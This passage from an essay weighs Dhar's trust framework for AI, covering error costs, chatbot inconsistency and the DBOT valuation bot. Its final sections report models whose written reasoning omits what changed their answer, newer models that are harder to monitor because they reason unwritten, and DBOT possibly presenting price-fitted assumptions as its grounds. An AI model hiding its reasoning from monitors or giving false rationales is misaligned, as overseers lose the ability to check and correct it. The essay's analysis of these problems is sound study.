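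Noisy data can also make explanations less informative. Rudin points out that many different models often fit the same data equally well, and that a variable can be important in one and irrelevant in another. Dhar made a similar point in his 2020 article, where he wrote that driving models trained on variations of a large data set will all identify the object ahead as a pedestrian, but market models trained on slightly different histories are likely to give conflicting predictions of tomorrow's direction. An investor who gets a perfectly faithful explanation of one market model may therefore learn little about the market.

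Some people are owed reasons no matter how accurate the model is. An applicant refused a loan may want to correct a mistake, improve the next application or challenge the lender's grounds, and a 99 per cent success rate with other applicants does not help with any of this. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules people cannot follow, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can follow but cannot make sense of. Laws on credit decisions mostly address inscrutability. A lender could disclose that an applicant's choice of web browser lowered the score, and the applicant would still not know whether counting it was fair.

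Dhar's framework could treat a legal duty to give reasons as regulation that raises the cost of an error. But this is a poor fit, because a lender must give reasons even when it is right to refuse a loan. The framework works best for decisions like Dhar's trades, where the people who accept the risk also bear the losses.

Max Shen's *Trust in AI* (2022) takes a position close to Dhar's emphasis on performance. Shen argued that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that people need to be able to run a model on whatever cases they choose. With the pneumonia network, a doctor could enter the same patient twice, first without asthma and then with it, and see the predicted risk fall. That test works on an opaque model only if the doctor thinks of asthma, whereas a readable model shows the rule that asthma lowers risk even to someone who was not looking for it. Recognizing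 that the rule was wrong still took medical knowledge.

Warwick Business School makes a related comparison with people, who cannot inspect each other's brains and build trust by asking for reasons, testing the answers and dealing with each other repeatedly. Because this process includes asking for reasons, the comparison supports explanation more than reliance on a track record alone.

An explanation can also make people trust a model without making it more trustworthy, as invented stories do for worthless trading rules. The CFA Institute post discusses charts that show how much each signal contributed to a trading decision, and cites Rudin's warning that an explanation produced afterwards by a separate method may not match what the model computed. Dhar gave a similar warning in NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar discusses machine learning in finance* (2017): "It's easy to fool yourself about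 how these things work."

The opposite mistake is to invest too little in explanations. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that teams may do this even when explanations would improve their forecasts by helping experts combine what they know with the model's output. For instance, a sales manager who sees that a forecast is based on last year's orders can lower it if a large customer has just gone out of business. The institute concludes that a company has to give its staff incentives to use explanations, because a transparent system does not ensure that anyone will use them.

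## Language models, opacity and trust since 2022

Dhar's 2016 framework dealt with systems that each do one job, such as filtering spam or predicting diabetes. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answers questions on almost any subject. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. In the July 2023 version of *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar wrote that AI now faced "a serious challenge of trust". He traced much of the problem to the fact that these networks store knowledge in a form people cannot read.

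### Why language models are hard to trust

A language model can learn from far more cases than a human expert meets in a lifetime, but Dhar considered its ability to explain itself very limited. Some of its answers are hallucinations, which are believable but made up. Most of its training text is uncurated, so it also picks up falsehoods and biases. Developers try to correct this by training the model to favour the kinds of answers people rate highly, but Dhar noted that this does not always work as intended. Opacity makes these problems worse because a false answer looks like a true one and the user cannot trace the source of either.

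The output can also vary when the input stays the same. Dhar wrote that people expect this of each other but expect machines to be consistent. He referred to his earlier article on financial decisions in *Insight*, Dhar (2022), which drew on research into human judgement and on two decades of running a machine-learning trading platform. It divided errors into bias and noise. Suppose a share is worth $100. An analyst who always values it at $90 is biased, and a client who learns this can add $10. An analyst whose valuations range from $80 to $120 on different days is noisy and may be right on average, but a client who asks only once cannot correct the answer.

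Part of a language model's noise comes from how it produces text. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the program usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely words. If "yes" has a probability of 60 per cent and "no" has 40, two runs will give different answers 48 per cent of the time. An engineer can remove most of this variation by making the program always pick the most likely word, but a small change in the question can still alter the probabilities.

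In *DBOT*, Dhar and Sedoc (2025) described asking ChatGPT in early November 2024 for a yes or no on buying each of five investments with a one-year horizon. It answered yes for the S&P 500, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese carmaker BYD, and no for the chipmaker Nvidia, with a reasonable comment about competition and short-term market corrections. Minutes later they asked essentially the same question without requiring a yes or no. When they then pressed for one, the answers on Nvidia and BYD had reversed. The earlier comment gave no sign that the decision was so unstable. Dhar had argued in 2019 that an algorithm's consistency made its record more revealing than a human manager's, but a chatbot used in this way loses much of that consistency.

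Dhar's most serious worry in the 2023 paper was hidden sub-goals. If people ask an AI system to save the planet, they don't know what intermediate goals it will adopt, and it might conclude that humans are the greatest danger. He called this the alignment problem and blamed it on inscrutability. A good record would offer little reassurance, because a harmful sub-goal might not affect the system's behaviour until the system had a chance to act on it.

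Dhar wrote that making AI explainable and truthful might be possible with existing methods, or might require a new paradigm or a combination of neural networks with symbolic AI, the explicit representations used in expert systems. The version in *Communications of the ACM*, which a library record dates to November 2024, omits the last two possibilities and keeps only the doubt about whether existing methods are enough. Dhar also softened his 2023 forecast that the current paradigm would "undoubtedly give way" to another, writing in 2024 that it would accommodate others.

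The later version of *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* also gives a reason, unrelated to the risk of error, for wanting explanations. AI systems can predict accurately how proteins fold, which helps in developing drugs, but they are poor at explaining the underlying mechanisms. Dhar wrote that this opacity hinders human understanding of nature and "places a high premium on explanation and transparency". An accurate prediction about a protein passes his 2013 test of predictive power, and a company can act on it, but it doesn't give a biologist an explanation of how the protein works.

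### One model, many error rates

One can infer from Dhar's framework that a track record is less useful for a general-purpose model, because the model has no single task, error rate or cost of error. Dhar came close to saying this in 2024, when he wrote that earlier AI systems had a specific purpose but general intelligence had emerged without one, so nobody can know whether a system's actions will match people's intentions in a particular situation.

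An invented chatbot that answers 10,000 questions shows the difficulty.

| Type of question | Questions | Errors | Cost of each error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 9,900 | 99 | $1 | $99 |
| Drug doses | 100 | 20 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 119 | | $200,099 |

The chatbot is right 98.8 per cent of the time, but it gets one in five patient questions about doses wrong. If dose questions double while the model and the total number of questions stay the same, the overall error rate rises only from 1.2 to 1.4 per cent, but the average cost per question doubles from $20 to $40.

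A user can recover some of the value of a track record by keeping the task, wording and model version constant, then scoring the results. Dhar told Sincere that he would not let AI decide where to invest unless he had already tested the system's outputs. He would also want to see how credible its answers were and how much they changed with a different investment thesis.

Dhar's 2025 book keeps the two-part test but calls it the trust heatmap. As Acronym describes it, predictability runs from totally random to a sure thing, cost of error runs from nil to very high, and the automation frontier still marks the limit of trust. The 2016 chart defined predictability more narrowly, by comparison with chance. Heatmaps usually show degrees by colour, so the new name suggests a gradual scale of trust in addition to the frontier line. Dhar also updated his favourite example, writing that 2025 might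 be an inflection point for driverless cars because they had started to become more aware of their surroundings.

The heatmap has no axis for transparency either. Dhar has put the test even more simply on podcasts. Daigle summarises it in *Using AI vs Human Intelligence* as how often a system is wrong and what its errors lead to, and Fischer quotes him to the same effect in *Thinking with Machines with Vasant Dhar*. This version is easier to remember than the 2016 definition but less exact, because a program can have a low error rate without any predictive ability.

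Counting wrong answers can also miss a problem that arises when many people use the same model. Acronym gives the example of businesses that use language models for marketing and end up sounding alike, which makes it harder for any of them to gain an advantage, even if each advertisement is accurate.

### Built to make sense

Dhar told Baker that machines are now "designed to make sense. They're not designed to be truthful." Companies employ many people to mark outputs as wrong or inappropriate, and he described truth as an afterthought in this process. He also thinks the word "hallucination" is misleading, because a language model makes up its true statements in the same way as its false ones.

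Dhar did not draw this conclusion in the interview, but if training favours text that makes sense, a model will tend to give sensible reasons for its wrong answers too. A user who asks "why?" and gets a good reply therefore learns little, unless the reply contains something the user can check.

Dhar nevertheless hopes that machines will take over some sense-making. He told Baker that until now machines have made predictions and people have made sense of them. He suggested using AI to make sense of government, which he called so opaque that few people understand how it operates, and said this could make institutions more transparent and easier to trust. His suggestion ties trust to understanding, which the heatmap leaves out. It works best where people can check the machine's account against a source. A citizen can look up a figure that a model quotes from a public budget, but would have to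 read much more of the budget to find what the model had omitted.

He wants the law to deal with harm mainly after it happens. In the same interview he opposed banning uses in advance if that would stifle innovation, although he would probably forbid a robot from arresting someone at home over unpaid taxes. He wants rules about who is liable when AI causes harm, because companies take seriously a credible threat of having to pay. This is compatible with the limits on liability he had suggested in 2016 if a company pays for harm up to some limit, but liability increases what companies pay for errors, while limits reduce it.

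Liability would also make the framework apply to more decisions, because a company that must compensate injured customers has a reason to count their losses as its own. However, a customer may first have to show what caused the injury, which an opaque model can make difficult.

Dhar considers AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, a "sell" because feelings matter. He told Baker that therapists and physicians owe a duty of care, that no such duty exists for AI, and that children may believe a chatbot cares about them. Errors in a friendship are also hard to define. A lonely user may rate harmful conversations highly, so a record based on those ratings would look good.

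An AI primary-care doctor, by contrast, is a "strong buy". Fischer quotes Dhar making the same distinction: "In physical health, I'm very optimistic. In mental health, not so." But his own figures cast doubt on the medical rating. He told Baker that AI might reach 75 or 80 per cent accuracy in health care, and that he was not willing to accept the consequences of a misdiagnosed or missed cancer. Suppose an average medical error costs $10,000 and a patient can tolerate an average loss of $100 per decision. The machine could then make at most one error per 100 decisions, but at 80 per cent accuracy it would make 20.

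There are ways to reconcile the two views. Dhar expects people to trust machines more in time, "or at least the physicians who have access to the AI", and a doctor who checks the machine's suggestions could catch some of its errors. A machine that exceeds the limit could also be better for patients than a hurried doctor, for example if the machine were wrong 20 per cent of the time and the doctor 25 per cent. Dhar's chart does not make this comparison, since its horizontal axis measures machines against chance. Primary care also includes many different decisions, and renewing a routine prescription may fall below the frontier while judging a chest pain stays above it. "Strong buy" fits his framework fairly well as a rating for a doctor's assistant, but the same rating for an unsupervised machine doctor would need much better evidence than the accuracy he gave Baker.

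### The Damodaran bot

Dhar has tried to build a more dependable system on top of language models. The Damodaran bot, or DBOT, values companies in the manner of Aswath Damodaran, an NYU colleague who has published thousands of valuations. Dhar and Sedoc began by training OpenAI's GPT-4o further on Damodaran's blog. The resulting model took its valuations from its internal numbers and did not reproduce Damodaran's analysis, but it wrote like him, which could easily have misled a reader who judged it by its prose.

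DBOT therefore values companies in Damodaran's own spreadsheet. The main inputs are sales growth, operating margin, the cost of capital (the return investors require) and sales per dollar of capital. Several agents (programs that use a language model for a limited job) collect data, read the news, vary the assumptions and write a report.

A reader can check this kind of arithmetic without understanding the language model. In a much simpler version, a company will produce $5 billion in cash next year, that amount will grow by 4 per cent a year for ever, and investors require a 9 per cent return. The company is then worth 5 / (0.09 − 0.04), or $100 billion. A reader who thinks 3 per cent growth is more likely can change only that figure and get about $83 billion.

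DBOT's report on BYD of 4 November 2024 valued the company at $420 a share. It assumed that revenue would grow by 10 per cent in the next year, 7 per cent a year through year ten and 4.4 per cent after that. Its other scenarios gave values from $417 to $468. An investor could dispute any of these assumptions, but the report is a less reliable guide to why DBOT used them. After an initial round in a fixed order, the language model selects which agent to call next, and Dhar and Sedoc wrote that they "abdicate control of attention" to it. Internist, by contrast, could print its real strategy because programmers had written it down. One of DBOT's agents can also adjust the inputs to bring a valuation closer to the market price. If it does, the report could present some assumptions as grounds for the valuation when the program had chosen them to fit the price.

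Dhar and Sedoc call the basis of DBOT's decisions transparent because DBOT sets it out in a written report. They also say that the agents' inner workings are "not fully understandable, even to their creators". These statements are compatible because the report adds explainability without making the language model interpretable. A more serious problem is that DBOT wrote convincing optimistic and pessimistic reports on BYD from the same numbers when they pushed it to. A report's persuasiveness is therefore no evidence for its conclusion, and they worried that ordinary investors would trust DBOT's reports too much.

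Damodaran judged the BYD report "for the most part, well done", though too long. He would have started by asking whether the move to electric cars would be as smooth as predicted, what role the Chinese government would play, and whether BYD would be confined to the cheaper end of the market. The answers could change the valuation a good deal. In the report, global electric car sales rise from about 8 million to 60 million by 2040, while Damodaran expected slower growth and a comeback for hybrids. A reader can check every reason in a report and still not notice that an important question is missing. Dhar and Sedoc compared Damodaran's questions to Simon's idea of giving structure to a messy problem, which Pople had applied to diagnosis, and said DBOT could not yet produce a comparable set.

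DBOT's valuation of SpaceX differed widely from that of Damodaran, whom the bot imitates. Dhar told Sincere that the company went public at $1.77 trillion, while Damodaran valued it at about $1.2 trillion and the bot at roughly $600 billion. He attributed the bot's figure largely to uncertainty about the company's AI business. The report set the bot's assumptions beside the market's so that investors could choose between them. This lets a reader find the source of the disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the bot improved on Damodaran's analysis or failed to reproduce it.

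A track record could help to settle that. Unlike ChatGPT's answers, DBOT's valuations of BYD stayed stable for a month, and Dhar and Sedoc argue that this stability makes it possible to test the system on past data. They report that BYD's shares rose considerably after DBOT valued them above the market price, but this is only one success. DBOT can value the whole S&P 500 in a day, but share prices tend to move together, so a year of results would provide much less evidence than 500 independent bets. Tests on past data may also be unreliable, because the language model may have learned the outcomes from its training text.

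A system's good record could create a new risk if it led many investors to rely on that system. Dhar (2026), in *What Does it Mean to Be Human?*, recalled a discussion at a hedge fund about what would happen if everyone trusted the bot. He told Sincere that such herding could cause bigger shocks. A shared system is much more dangerous for a market than separate systems with the same error rate. If 1,000 investors use separate systems that each err 5 per cent of the time, about 50 of them are wrong on a typical decision. If they all use the same system, all 1,000 are wrong on one decision in 20.

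### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

DBOT's spreadsheet at least ensures that the stated assumptions produce the stated value. An ordinary chatbot's explanation has no such link to its answer, because the model generates both as text. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can test whether that reasoning is complete. For example, they can add a note to a question saying that a professor prefers answer B. If the model switches from A to B and its written reasoning discusses only the merits of B, the reasoning has left out the note that changed the answer.

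Newer models may be leaving more of their reasoning out of what they write. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of work at the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasons these models write down may still be true, but a reader who finds nothing wrong in them has less assurance than before.

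Researchers can instead examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic has described work on internal "thoughts" in Claude that do not appear in its output, and has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. These translations are also a trained model's output, so researchers need an independent way to check them.

Researchers are still far from fully explaining how language models work. Anthropic's team used to aim to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and in December 2026 the team described a shift towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that turn their internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be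 a main line of defence. A group at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

Partial methods can still help someone decide whether to rely on an answer. An engineer who finds that the professor's note caused the switch from A to B has good reason to distrust B, even without understanding the rest of the network.
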